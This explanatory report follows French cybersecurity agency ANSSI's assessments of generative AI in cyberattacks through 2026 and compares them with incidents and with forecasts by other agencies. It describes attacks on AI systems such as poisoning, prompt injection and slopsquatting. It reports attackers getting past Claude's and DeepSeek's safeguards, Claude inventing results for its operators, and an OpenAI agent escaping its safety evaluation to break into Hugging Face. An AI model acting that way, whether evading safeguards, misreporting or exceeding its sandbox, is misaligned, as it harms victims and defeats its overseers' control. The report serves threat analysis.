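# ANSSI's assessments of generative AI in cyberattacks, 2025–2026

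## What ANSSI said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025

ANSSI (Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information) is France's cybersecurity agency. The government created it in July 2009, and it reports to the Secretary-General for Defence and National Security, who serves under the Prime Minister. Its work is defensive, because France separates network protection from offensive operations. ANSSI also runs CERT-FR, the government's incident response centre, which publishes its threat reports. Director-general Vincent Strubel told a parliamentary committee in May 2026 that his teams had handled about 1,360 incidents a year in 2024 and 2025 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 67*, 2026).

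Generative AI systems produce text, images, video or code using models trained on large datasets. The best known are large language models, which work with text and computer code. Analysts describe a cyberattack as a series of steps called the attack chain or "kill chain". The attacker picks a target and gathers information about it, gets in (often through a deceptive e-mail or a software flaw), installs malicious code, moves on to other machines and finally steals or encrypts data. A model that drafts the deceptive e-mail helps with one step. An AI agent, which is a model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line, could in principle do more because it chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal.

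ANSSI issued *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025) for the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The document is mainly about attacks on AI systems rather than attacks that use AI. Hub France IA's *Analyse des attaques sur les systèmes de l'IA* (2026), a white paper produced jointly with the cybersecurity hub Campus Cyber, calls these attacks "on" AI and attacks "with" AI. CERT-FR also published a threat report in February 2025, ANSSI's *Cloud computing* (2025), about attacks on rented computing infrastructure. ANSSI addressed attacks that use AI in its full threat assessment, *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026), published on 4 February 2026.

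### The summit text and its one paragraph on attackers

ANSSI presented the summit text on 7 February 2025, at scientific meetings organised by the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. Five French public bodies worked on it with ANSSI, including the data protection authority CNIL and the defence ministry's AI agency. Cybersecurity and intelligence agencies from 18 other countries co-signed it, including those of Germany, the United Kingdom, Canada, India and South Korea. In its press release of 12 February, *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), ANSSI counted 19 international partners. That is one more than the number of countries because the French edition of the text, *Développer la confiance dans l'IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), lists two Dutch agencies, the national cybersecurity centre and the intelligence service AIVD. No United States agency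 signed, although the text builds on guidelines for secure AI development that the American agency CISA and its British counterpart issued in November 2023.

The document is short, and much of it is advice, such as mapping suppliers, limiting an AI system's connections to other systems, and keeping a human in charge of critical actions. The co-signers deliberately left out the use of AI for attack or defence because, they said, academic papers and other frameworks already covered it well. They discussed attackers' use of AI only in one paragraph of the introduction and briefly in the advice to governments, whom they asked to support research into emerging offensive uses.

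The co-signers wrote that AI already amplifies existing techniques by lowering the expertise an attacker needs and making attacks larger in scale and more efficient. They reported seeing these effects in phishing and other social engineering (deceiving people to get at their machines), in vulnerability scanning and in the development of malicious code. For the future, they wrote that malicious use of AI is "expected to grow increasingly sophisticated" and that advanced generative AI "could enable large-scale, cost-effective attacks across the cyber-kill chain".

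The signatories predicted a direction when they wrote "expected". Their statement using "could" is much weaker, because it would still be true if nothing of the kind ever happened. They gave no date or probability for either statement, and they didn't support their observations with an incident or a named group. Readers can therefore check whether the things the paragraph describes happened, but not whether they happened sooner or later than ANSSI thought.

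The French edition differs slightly, and the text is short enough that the differences matter. In English, malicious use is "expected" to grow. In French, ANSSI wrote that it was *susceptible de* spread and improve, which is closer to "liable to". The observed effects are the same except for "vulnerability scanning", which in English usually means checking systems for known weaknesses. The French *recherche de vulnérabilités* can also mean looking for undiscovered flaws, a much harder task. The narrower English reading is probably safer, because the foreign agencies signed the English version and ANSSI still described the search for vulnerabilities a year later as one of the harder things to do with generative AI.

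### Poisoning, extraction and evasion

The agency said far more about attacks against AI systems. It started from the premise that an AI system is first of all software. It runs on servers, depends on other people's code and has administrator accounts, so an intruder can break into it in all the ordinary ways. ANSSI also described three kinds of attack that exist only because the system contains a trained model, and its press release gives an example of each.

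Poisoning means altering a model's training data or parameters to change its answers. The change can affect every answer or only the response to one particular input. A change limited to one input is harder to notice because the system otherwise works normally. ANSSI gave the example of a secure warehouse with AI-assisted video surveillance. An attacker tampers with the model so that it treats anyone dressed in a certain colour as not suspicious, and a person wearing that colour does not trigger an alarm. The agency added that such an attack would be particularly complex and require a great deal of preparation.

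In an extraction attack, the attacker recovers confidential material from an AI system after it has been trained. This material may be the training data, the model's parameters or its configuration. ANSSI gave the hypothetical example of industrial espionage against a pharmaceutical company whose AI system holds vaccine formulas or drug patents.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the model's input without altering the model itself. For example, a fraudster might adjust the details of a transfer until a bank's AI fraud detection system classes it as legitimate. A check of the model's files would find nothing wrong.

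Indirect prompt injection fits the scheme awkwardly. An attacker hides instructions in outside content, such as a web page or an e-mail, that a language model will later read and may follow. In the summit text, ANSSI discussed the technique under the dangers of connecting AI systems to other systems, where it could let an attacker steal data or run commands remotely. ANSSI considers the risk greatest when the other system controls industrial equipment. The technique could be called evasion, because the attacker manipulates an input, but Hub France IA describes prompt injection as a poisoning of the data in the prompt. The label affects incident counts, because a statement that nobody has seen a case of "poisoning" in ANSSI's sense does not cover prompt injection.

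ANSSI said in its press release that conventional attacks were still the most credible ones against AI systems, and that the new kinds would remain less credible "in the near future" (*dans un avenir proche*). The summit text gives part of the reasoning. ANSSI and its partners argued that poisoning takes significant effort because developers' practices tend to make models more resistant to it, whereas breaking into the servers that host an AI system is a plausible and critical route. The agency still wanted organisations to prepare for the new attacks, because they can happen at any stage of a system's life, from data collection onwards, and because the cause of an AI system's error is unusually hard to trace.

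On 11 February, ANSSI presented a scenario about attacks on the AI supply chain to about 250 people at Campus Cyber, as it recounted in *AI & Cyber* (2025). Of these, 200 were AI and cybersecurity professionals, and the rest were facilitators and observers. In the scenario, opportunistic attackers first used a flaw in an open-source model to leak data through an AI office assistant. A state attacker then poisoned the data behind an airport's video surveillance. Participants named the separation between AI researchers and security researchers as a major obstacle to spotting new threats of this kind, according to ANSSI's summary of the discussions, *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices*.

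### How the forecast has fared

"The near future" has no fixed end, but a year is a fair first test. In February 2026 ANSSI stated that it knew of no poisoning incidents. That carries some weight, because the agency handles well over a thousand incidents a year and investigates long espionage campaigns by states. A similar statement about ransomware would carry more, because companies know within hours that their files have been encrypted but may never find out that a surveillance model ignores one colour of jacket. ANSSI had itself warned that suspected attacks on AI systems are difficult to investigate. The statement also covers only poisoning, so it doesn't show how often anyone has tried extraction or evasion.

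One of the reasons behind the forecast has since weakened. In the same assessment, ANSSI cited research by the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which reportedly showed that about 250 malicious documents are enough to poison a generative model, and that this number stays roughly constant however large the training data are. If so, an attacker needs little material, but would still have to get it into the data that a developer collects, and would have to gain something from poisoning the model that a stolen password could not provide more easily.

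In one case that ANSSI could document, criminals used password-stealing malware between 2022 and 2023 to take over more than 100,000 ChatGPT accounts, which they resold on forums. The agency's other examples of threats to AI systems also involve old methods used on a new kind of software. An open-source model for writing code can be malicious and install a backdoor as soon as a user downloads it. Attackers can also exploit flaws in servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools and data.

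The exception is slopsquatting. Language models that write code sometimes refer to software packages that do not exist. Attackers collect these invented names, publish malicious packages under them and wait for programmers to install what the model recommended. ANSSI described this attack, which exploits a weakness peculiar to AI, as already in use. It belongs to none of the three families listed the year before (poisoning, extraction and evasion), because the attacker does not alter the model or its input, or take data out of it. The forecast may therefore have been right about those three families but incomplete.

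In its *Cyber Threat Overview 2025* (2026), ANSSI still described attacks on AI systems as something that may happen. The attacks it had seen involved criminals who posed as technical support, hijacked phone numbers or misused legitimate remote-access software. AnyDesk, a commercial remote-access program, appeared in a ransomware attack on a hospital in October 2025.

Two cases from 2026 show attackers taking more interest in AI software, again with familiar methods. In the first, compromised versions of PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, appeared on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. wetandseaai's *IA agentique la nouvelle menace des supply chains en 2026* (2026) lists among its sources the vulnerability record and a news report of a campaign that struck Lightning along with SAP and Intercom, two suppliers of ordinary business software. This range of targets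 suggests the attackers were after software suppliers in general. The case also closely resembles the supply-chain scenario in the summit text, where an attack on an open-source library endangers the AI system built on it.

The second case concerns OpenClaw, an AI agent that people install on their own devices and extend with add-ons called "skills". The security firm Antiy confirmed 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, the marketplace for these add-ons, according to longform.social. The number of victims could be much larger or smaller. The method is again conventional, since malicious add-ons have affected web browsers and phones for years. But according to Stormshield's *OpenClaw Claude risks and retrospectives*, a security incident with OpenClaw can do much more harm because the agent carries out many actions on its own, often with elevated privileges.

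Even so, known attacks look few compared with the number of AI systems now open to attack. In *Sécurité des agents IA*, a talk given in Paris in May, Matteo Dora (2026) observed that AI had produced many incidents but few attackers. Dora called this a "Fermi paradox" for AI security, after the physicist's question about why we have found no sign of aliens. The evidence up to that spring still supported ANSSI's comparison, that attackers were more likely to harm an AI system with a tampered package or a stolen account than by poisoning a model.

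Strubel nevertheless told deputies that same month that AI does not yet have the security guarantees of conventional software, according to the Assemblée nationale. He warned that if organisations everywhere quickly deploy the same few models, they risk a "monoculture" whose shared weaknesses might only become apparent later, at a critical moment.

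## The threat assessment of February 2026

A year after the Paris summit, ANSSI examined attackers' use of AI in its threat assessment of 4 February 2026 (CERTFR-2026-CTI-001), whose subtitle describes it as a summary of the threat in 2025. Three of its twelve pages deal with attackers' use of generative AI, and another three list references. In the foreword, ANSSI warned that attackers and organisations are changing how they use AI so quickly that the threat needs regular reassessment.

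### What ANSSI had not seen

ANSSI began by stating that it knew of no cyberattack on French actors carried out with the help of AI, and that it had not itself identified any AI system able to perform every stage of an attack autonomously.

In the second statement, ANSSI wrote that it had identified no such system *en propre*, meaning through its own work, which leaves open that somebody else had found one. In November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had reported an espionage campaign run largely by an AI agent, but ANSSI did not cite that report. The statement also covers only systems that carry out "every stage", which excludes any system that still needs a person to break into the first machine.

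The first statement is harder to reconcile with a later passage on the same page, where ANSSI wrote that its investigations had several times found websites that appeared to be made with generative AI. The sites looked legitimate, but attackers used them to host malicious code or to profile visitors, which means collecting technical data about them in order to choose whom to attack. ANSSI's *Cyber Threat Overview 2025* added that the agency found the sites while investigating private cyberwarfare, the business of companies that develop offensive tools for customers. Some paragraphs contained text unrelated to the rest of the page, which gave the sites away.

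ANSSI did not explain how the two observations fit together. The sites may have been used against targets outside France, or the agency may count an attack as AI-aided only if a model takes part in the intrusion itself. It may also have considered a site that only "seems" AI-generated too little evidence. In any of these cases, the statement covers only what ANSSI can notice, and the clue here was a mistake that a more careful attacker would have corrected before putting the site online. Elsewhere in the synthesis, ANSSI acknowledged that it is difficult to judge attackers' progress only from their interactions with targets. An incident response team sees the deceptive e-mail but seldom learns who or what wrote it, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that French organisations have escaped such attacks.

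### The evidence by stage of the attack

ANSSI organised its examples by stage of the attack chain. Most concern an "intrusion set" (*mode opératoire d'attaque*), meaning the tools, infrastructure and methods that analysts attribute to a single attacker. ANSSI describes such a set as "reputedly" linked to a country because it does not itself accuse that country's government.

The first examples are about choosing and deceiving targets. Operators linked to Iran reportedly used Gemini, Google's AI assistant, to research experts and organisations of interest. ANSSI took this from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), a study of the prompts that known state-backed groups had typed into Gemini. One group, APT42, accounted for more than 30% of the Iranian groups' use. It used Gemini to research individual policy and defence experts, prepare material tailored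 to an American defence organisation and translate text into fluent English.

Charcoal Typhoon, reputedly linked to China, reportedly used generative AI in 2024 to write phishing content. In a footnote, ANSSI added that, according to Microsoft, the group had already targeted France, Taiwan, Thailand, Mongolia and Nepal. This makes the agency's opening statement look slightly weaker, though it does not show that any of the AI-written messages went to French recipients. Lazarus, reputedly linked to North Korea, reportedly used generative AI between 2024 and 2025 to create false company and employee profiles on social networks. Criminals can also buy deepfakes (video or audio made or altered with AI) for a few dozen dollars and use them to impersonate people.

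ANSSI gave three examples of malicious code involving language models, one of them from a real attack. In 2024, the operators of TA547 reportedly compromised a German company with the help of a script written by a language model. The other two examples, PromptLock and Promptflux, are programs that call a language model while running.

PromptLock is ransomware that contains instructions in ordinary language, which a language model turns into scripts for stealing and encrypting files. The security firm ESET (2025) announced it in August as the first known AI-powered ransomware, after samples turned up on the file-scanning site VirusTotal. Two days later, ESET learned that PromptLock was a research prototype, according to *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, a statement by New York University's engineering school, NYU Tandon. ANSSI correctly described it as a prototype.

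The prototype in *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) carries out a substantial part of a ransomware attack. It surveys one computer, picks out sensitive files, acts on them and writes the ransom note. However, the experiment assumed that the attacker had already infected the machine, and it left out the initial break-in, the spread to other machines, the evasion of security software and the negotiation of a ransom. Although the paper described a "closed-loop attack campaign without human involvement", which sounds like the system ANSSI said it had not identified, the prototype does not contradict ANSSI's statement about "every stage".

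The source for Promptflux is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in November 2025. One version of the program prompts Gemini to rewrite its entire source code every hour, so that antivirus software looking for known code will not recognise it. ANSSI reported the hourly rewriting and commented that such programs suggest relatively sophisticated developers. It did not mention that Google considered Promptflux still in development or testing, and unable to compromise a victim's device or network. In another version, the developer had disabled the function that replaces the code. Google has not linked the program to a particular group, though the file names suggest financially motivated criminals.

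ANSSI's selection from that article is odd. Google Threat Intelligence Group listed five malicious programs with new AI features, and ANSSI named the two experimental ones but not the three that attackers had already used in real operations. The most important omission is Promptsteal, which APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, used against Ukraine in 2025. Promptsteal queries a language model for commands to collect documents and system information. Google called this its first observation of malware querying a model in live operations. ANSSI follows APT28 closely, so the group's absence here is surprising. The agency probably understated what its own source showed about malicious code.

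The last stage with a reported case is the sorting of stolen data. In February 2025 Ukraine's cyber defence department stated that Russian operators had used generative AI to analyse large amounts of data stolen from their victims and find what was worth reading. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already judged it "highly likely", in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), that models able to summarise data quickly would help attackers identify valuable material. Language models are good at reading large numbers of documents, often in a foreign language, which attackers would otherwise have to do themselves.

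### Who uses the models and what they gain

To show how widely attackers had adopted generative AI, ANSSI cited Google's count of the intrusion sets whose operators had used Gemini: at least ten linked to Iran, twenty to China, nine to North Korea and three to Russia. The total is at least 42, not counting criminal groups.

The count is a poor measure of how much each country's groups rely on AI. China had the most groups, but Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the Iranian ones used Gemini most heavily. Google could count only groups that used Gemini, so the low Russian figure may reflect the use of other tools more than a low use of AI. Google suggested that Russian operators might be avoiding Western platforms for fear of surveillance, running models on their own machines, or preferring a different Western product.

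Not everything these groups typed was an attack. Google said Chinese operators often resembled an IT administrator trying to save time, but the commands an administrator uses also help an intruder who is already inside a network. North Korean operators drafted cover letters and looked up average salaries, probably to help place IT workers under false identities in Western companies. One Russian group wanted published malware rewritten in another programming language, but most of the other Russian activity appeared harmless. Google concluded that AI was "not yet the game-changer" it is sometimes described as, because Google had seen productivity gains but no new capabilities.

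Google published those findings in January 2025, a year before ANSSI used them. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group revised that view, writing that attackers had gone beyond productivity gains and were deploying new AI-enabled malware. Eight days after ANSSI's synthesis, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) again described productivity gains, this time in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development during the last quarter of 2025. The two descriptions are compatible, because a few groups of attackers were trying new kinds of malware while most used the models to do familiar work faster.

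ANSSI similarly distinguished between attackers by maturity. For the most mature, generative AI is becoming a convenient general-purpose tool, comparable to Cobalt Strike or Metasploit, two widely available tools for breaking into systems. These attackers can use it to produce deceptive content in bulk and in several languages, research targets faster and write code with no recognisable signature of its author. For beginners, it is closer to a tutor that answers their technical questions and makes them more productive. Both groups can act faster, and therefore on a larger scale.

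Most of this comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group, which had drawn the same contrast between skilled and less skilled users, using the same two software packages as a comparison. The NCSC had been more specific in its 2024 forecast for the following two years. It expected novices to gain most in phishing and other social engineering, where they started from a low base, and to gain nothing in moving from one compromised machine to the next. It expected highly capable states to be best placed to use AI in advanced operations, which need expertise and good training data. If that is right, learning from AI helps more beginners get into a network but doesn't make them much more dangerous once they are inside. The forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI during the two years.

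Commercial models have safeguards against such uses. Attackers try to bypass these safeguards, and ANSSI noted that criminal forums have offered services to help them do so since 2024. Sellers have also advertised "unrestricted" models such as WormGPT and FraudGPT since 2023. These models cost about a hundred dollars a month, and their quality is very uneven.

### How good the sources are

ANSSI cites twenty works in its chapter on attackers' use of AI. Fourteen come from security or technology companies, including three from Google. Only two, both NCSC forecasts, come from a public authority. ANSSI took the Ukrainian statement from a news site owned by Recorded Future, another security company.

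ANSSI did not confirm any of its cases in which an identified attacker used AI for an operation. It reported them in the French conditional, which passes on a claim without confirming it, so *auraient utilisé* means "reportedly used". These cases involved the Iranian operators, Charcoal Typhoon, Lazarus, TA547 and the Russian operators in Ukraine's account. ANSSI used the indicative for PromptLock and Promptflux, but PromptLock is a university experiment and Promptflux was unfinished. The AI-generated websites are the only evidence ANSSI gathered itself, and it hedged its description of them with "seeming".

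This caution is reasonable, because companies have commercial reasons to publish such cases. A firm that sells protection benefits from an alarming discovery, as the PromptLock case suggests. A firm that sells a model wants to show that its safeguards work, and Google reported that attackers had failed to get round Gemini's. The evidence is also incomplete, because a model's supplier can read an attacker's requests but usually cannot see how the answers were used, while an agency like ANSSI sees the attack but not the requests. Establishing how much AI contributed to a particular intrusion would require combining both kinds of evidence, and ANSSI gave no case in which anyone had done so.

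The general account of how attackers use AI is still fairly well supported. Several companies with different products and customers described the same uses, which are what one would expect from software that is good at writing, translating and coding. The evidence on how many attacks succeeded because of AI is much weaker.

### What ANSSI expected

ANSSI made three statements about the future use of AI in attacks:

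1. It is "plausible" that attackers will continue to use these technologies and that this will let them *améliorer significativement le niveau, la quantité, la diversité et l'efficacité* of their attacks, that is, significantly improve their level, quantity, diversity and effectiveness. ANSSI expected this *particulièrement sur les environnements peu sécurisés*, above all against poorly secured systems. It gave no date.
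2. It is also "plausible" that the most mature attackers' increasingly rapid mastery of generative AI "could" (*pourrait*) lead to *l'automatisation complète ou quasi-complète d'une chaîne d'attaque*, the full or near-full automation of an attack chain. The horizon is *à court ou moyen terme*, in the short or medium term.
3. Recent progress in finding software flaws "could" benefit attackers "in the future" (*à l'avenir*).

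The first of these predictions is the firmest, although ANSSI called it only "plausible" when the agency's own examples suggest it had already begun to come true. The second is bolder but hedged twice, since ANSSI called it plausible that something could happen. Its meaning depends largely on "near-full", which would arguably cover an attack in which people choose the target, approve a few decisions and leave the rest to an AI agent. ANSSI did not say how long the medium term is. It gave no source for the prediction either, but its general page *Artificial intelligence (AI)* also names the automation of attacks among the opportunities that AI creates for attackers.

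The first expectation does have a source, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025. The NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" continue to make parts of cyber intrusions more effective and efficient, and so increase the frequency and intensity of cyber threats. It considered it "highly likely" that the volume and impact of intrusions would grow up to 2027. Both terms come from a fixed scale used by British government analysts, in which each term stands for a range of probabilities.

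ANSSI's version is worded less strongly and covers slightly more. The British text also addresses the level, quantity and effectiveness of attacks. Its position on diversity is less clear, because the NCSC expected attackers to improve existing techniques rather than create new ones. It did foresee a wider range of attackers, as criminals packaged AI tools and sold them to novices, and ANSSI may have had this in mind. The remark about poorly secured systems matches the NCSC's prediction of a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that do not. The NCSC explained that once a supplier announces a flaw, owners race to install the fix before attackers exploit it. The time between announcement and exploitation had already shrunk to days, and AI would "almost certainly" shorten it further.

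The NCSC also made forecasts that ANSSI did not repeat. It expected the most significant development to come from AI-assisted research into software flaws, and saw a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not improve. It warned that technical surprise was likely.

The two agencies differ in how much automation they expect. The NCSC considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and thought that skilled people would have to stay involved, while experimenting with automating individual steps. The statements do not strictly contradict each other, since ANSSI's medium term may run past 2027, near-full automation is easier to achieve than full automation, and ANSSI did not require the attack to be advanced. But the NCSC's assessment gives defenders more reason than ANSSI's to expect attacks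 to need skilled people until 2027. ANSSI was writing nine months later, which is a long time in this field, and may have seen more. It did not mention that it was departing from the NCSC's assessment, which it had cited two pages earlier.

ANSSI returned to the subject in March 2026, with a single page on AI in its annual review, the *Panorama de la cybermenace 2025*. According to the review, generative AI and its rapidly changing uses "represent" a *potentiel accélérateur* of attackers' capabilities. The English edition, the *Cyber Threat Overview 2025*, followed on 19 May and is more cautious, saying that they "may represent a potential accelerator". The French heading refers to opportunities that attackers have seized, while the English one refers only to opportunities that the technology provides.

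Both editions add that attackers' adoption of generative AI depends on their objectives and "above all, on their level of maturity", in ANSSI's English wording. This is consistent with the February distinction between experts and beginners, but shifts the emphasis. If adoption depends on maturity, generative AI mainly helps groups that are already dangerous, rather than the least experienced attackers, whom a tutor that anyone can consult ought to help. The agency did not repeat its prediction about automating a whole attack chain, and referred readers to the February synthesis for an overview of the threat.

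## Attacks carried out by AI agents, late 2025 to December 2026

Before ANSSI called the near-full automation of an attack plausible, Anthropic had already reported a case that came close. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign by a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and links to the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got past the model's safeguards by posing as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. People still chose the targets and approved the most important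 steps, and few of the intrusions succeeded.

The percentage is Anthropic's own estimate of how much of the work the model did. It does not measure how much the model mattered, since a person can do very little of the work and still pick the victim and decide when to use a stolen password. Anthropic also published no technical traces that other security firms could look for in their customers' networks, so outsiders had to take the account largely on trust. The account is more believable because Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that did not work. The operators therefore had to check what it told them, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

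ANSSI had time to include the campaign in its February assessment, which cites an article by the security company Palo Alto Networks dated 25 November 2025, eleven days after Anthropic's announcement. The agency may have left the campaign out because it was unwilling to rely on one company's word. People did part of the work, so the campaign does not contradict ANSSI's statement about "every stage" of an attack. But if 80 to 90% counts as "near-full" automation, ANSSI was presenting as a future possibility something that Anthropic said had already happened.

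### Taiwan, Spain and the Netherlands

The next well-documented case was an attack on Taiwan's government. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, a suspected China-linked operator ran the campaign from 1 to 4 July 2026. The Israeli security firm Dream described a system of several AI agents that planned the intrusion, carried it out and corrected its own mistakes with minimal human steering. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* called it the first fully autonomous attack on a government. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the incident but described it as a hybrid of conventional hacking and AI agents, including OpenClaw, whose malicious add-ons had caused trouble earlier in the year. The ministry said the affected agencies had since repaired the damage.

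The ministry's account is probably more reliable, because the ministry investigated the affected systems and has no security product to sell. Even Dream's description allows for some human steering, so the AI system probably did not carry out the attack alone.

Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) announced in mid-September that it had received its first notification of a data breach carried out by an AI agent. Markovic (2026) writes in *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* that the agent looked for weaknesses in generic files, then logged in to a company's system. It explored the application on its own until it found a flaw, which it used to alter personal data and access invoices.

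Press accounts disagree about how independently the agent acted. Boero (2026), in *Une IA a piraté une entreprise toute seule, cette fois en Espagne*, wrote that an AI hacked the company on its own from start to finish. Corpas (2026), in *Un agente de IA protagoniza un ciberataque en España*, wrote that the agent carried out only several phases of the attack. According to TIC's en la Web's *La AEPD registra el primer ataque con agente de IA* (2026), a third party used an agent based on a well-known language model.

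The authority's own statement fits the more modest versions, since it describes the agent as working by itself while it searched the application. The AEPD's deputy director, Francisco Pérez Bes, warned that the information came from the victim's notification and needed further analysis. A company that has just been hacked cannot easily tell from its logs whether somebody was supervising the agent. Pérez Bes saw no statistical trend in a single notification, but he took it as a significant sign that AI-supported attacks were no longer a theoretical risk.

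In September, an attacker broke into the systems of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), which finds insecure systems and warns their owners. DIVD lists the break-in among its cases as an attack "involving AI agents". Muncaster (2026) reports in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* that the intruder used two zero-day vulnerabilities in Zammad, a help-desk program. The agent took full control of the system within seconds, stole data and moved on to other services, according to Paganini (2026), in *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds*.

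That covers most of the attack chain, including the spread to other systems, which the PromptLock researchers had left out of their experiment. Claessens (2026), in *Une IA autonome s'introduit chez des experts en cybersécurité*, wrote that the agent chose its next actions itself but was clumsy, and that its speed caused errors that disrupted the attack. In this account, the agent ran only part of the intrusion, and it is unclear what the human operator did. The DIVD case is therefore stronger evidence for ANSSI's prediction of near-full automation than against the statement that no system could carry out every stage.

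### Artex and the autumn wave

Most of the cases reported in autumn 2026 involve tools that security professionals made for their own use. The best known is Artex, a framework that coordinates several AI agents for penetration testing, or attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. It became public in July 2026, according to *Test d'intrusion* (Marchive, 2026). Attackers soon used it against organisations without their permission. *La vague de l'AI agentique offensive s'étend* (Marchive, 2026) reported that the wave of attacks began in Asia in September and was still spreading at the start of December. Artex's creator removed the code from GitHub, but copies circulate widely and the FBI has issued warnings, according to *ARTEX*, an article on Developpez.com.

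Such a framework works in a loop. It searches for weaknesses, selects a suitable tool, evaluates the result, then plans and carries out the next step. Attackers have automated parts of their work for decades, but an ordinary script stops when it encounters a system its author did not foresee, while an agent can try another approach.

On 16 November, Google reported a multi-agent attack system whose targets included French sites. Switzerland first reported successful attacks involving AI agents on 25 November. The victims were several companies and critical infrastructure operators from at least two sectors, according to ICTjournal's *C'est officiel* (2026). The agents exploited default or easily guessed passwords and known software flaws. Switzerland's Federal Office for Cybersecurity did not identify the victims or disclose their losses. It advised organisations to install critical fixes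 within 24 hours on any system reachable from the internet.

Lahousse (2026) reported in *AI agenten bij Vlaamse gemeenten en het DIVD* that every attack with an agent that the Swiss office knew of had led to a break-in. This probably reflects which attacks people report. An organisation whose defences held may never have noticed the attempt, and would have little reason to tell the government if it had.

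In Belgium, the security firm Secutec found that an attacker had stolen personal data on residents and employees of 82 Flemish municipalities, which together have about 1.2 million inhabitants. The attacker took the data from a company that provides services to the municipalities. According to Lahousse, anyone on the internet could reach the company's administration system, which had a weak administrator password, and the company had neither encrypted the files nor kept each municipality's data separate. The stolen data include national register numbers and bank account numbers, and at least one municipality's data are for sale. The attacker's agent ran on DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, after the attacker bypassed the model's refusals.

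SOCRadar, which had investigated the Flemish theft with Secutec, also examined the server of a French-speaking criminal known as BabidiGhost. BabidiGhost's agent attacked 19,979 installations of Metabase, a program for analysing business data, and gained the highest administrator rights on 1,093 of them, or about 5%, without using a zero-day vulnerability. By the criminal's own accounts, the language model cost about 27 dollars in total, or two to three cents per successful takeover.

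States use these tools too. Microsoft reported on 25 November that the groups using Artex included Salt Typhoon, linked to China, and Onyx Sleet, linked to North Korea. In one campaign by another group, Storm-0940, Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed logins, peaking at 2,900 a minute. In several intrusions, the attackers gained privileged access within three hours of their first attempt. Le Monde Informatique's *Artex* (2026) added that attackers had reportedly used the framework against the European Commission, in an attack confirmed on 19 November. A second Le Monde Informatique article, *Artex* (2026) of 30 November, reported that some campaigns cost up to 1,500 dollars in AI fees. That is far more than BabidiGhost paid, but very little for a state.

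The number of attacks is harder to establish than their cost. On 23 November the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit organisation that scans the internet for security problems, found about 4,200 publicly reachable installations of 15 such frameworks. Artex made up about 70% of them on most days. Some must belong to legitimate testers, and a careful attacker would not leave one in public view, so the figure could overstate or understate the number of attackers. The trend is more informative. The Swiss office found that the number of reachable agents had nearly doubled since October, and Britain's NCSC had seen a clear increase in AI-assisted attacks since September.

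The evidence on speed is better. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, measured the time between commands in some of the attacks it investigated. In those attacks, a person started the work and then handed it to an agent, and the median time fell from 23.9 seconds to 1.4 seconds after the handover.

People shape these attacks in other ways. During an incident in Belgium, the security firm NVISO found a backdoor that it believes Artex had installed to give the attacker lasting access. This was unusual, because attacks with Artex tend to be quick thefts, and NVISO suspects the operator had asked for the backdoor. Somebody also has to set up a server, connect a model and choose the targets.

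With those exceptions, the attacks of autumn 2026 were close to what ANSSI had called near-full automation. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, warned on 26 November that the frameworks could attack targets "largely" independently, even with freely available models. This was about ten months after ANSSI's assessment, which is within any reasonable reading of "short or medium term".

ANSSI was less accurate about who would automate attacks. It had expected the most mature attackers to do so. States did adopt agents, but so did a criminal with 27 dollars and someone else's framework. Attackers no longer needed much skill once someone had packaged it in a program that anyone could download. This is close to the NCSC's forecast about packaged AI tools, although Artex was free and came from a penetration tester's toolkit.

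### Agents that left their test environments

Some intrusions in 2026 had no malicious operator. AI companies test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks by giving them targets in a closed environment. Several times in the summer of 2026, the environment was not fully isolated, and the models broke into systems outside it.

In July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, discovered an intruder in part of its production infrastructure. In its statement, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said the intrusion was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The agent belonged to OpenAI and had broken out of an internal safety evaluation. It gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had tampered with public models or the software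 the company distributes.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in through a detection system that uses language models to sort through security data. It then used other models to reconstruct what had happened from a log of about 17,600 events, according to The Chertoff Group's *Inside the OpenAI–Hugging Face Agentic Breach*. The consultancy thinks this may be the first fully autonomous attack by an agent.

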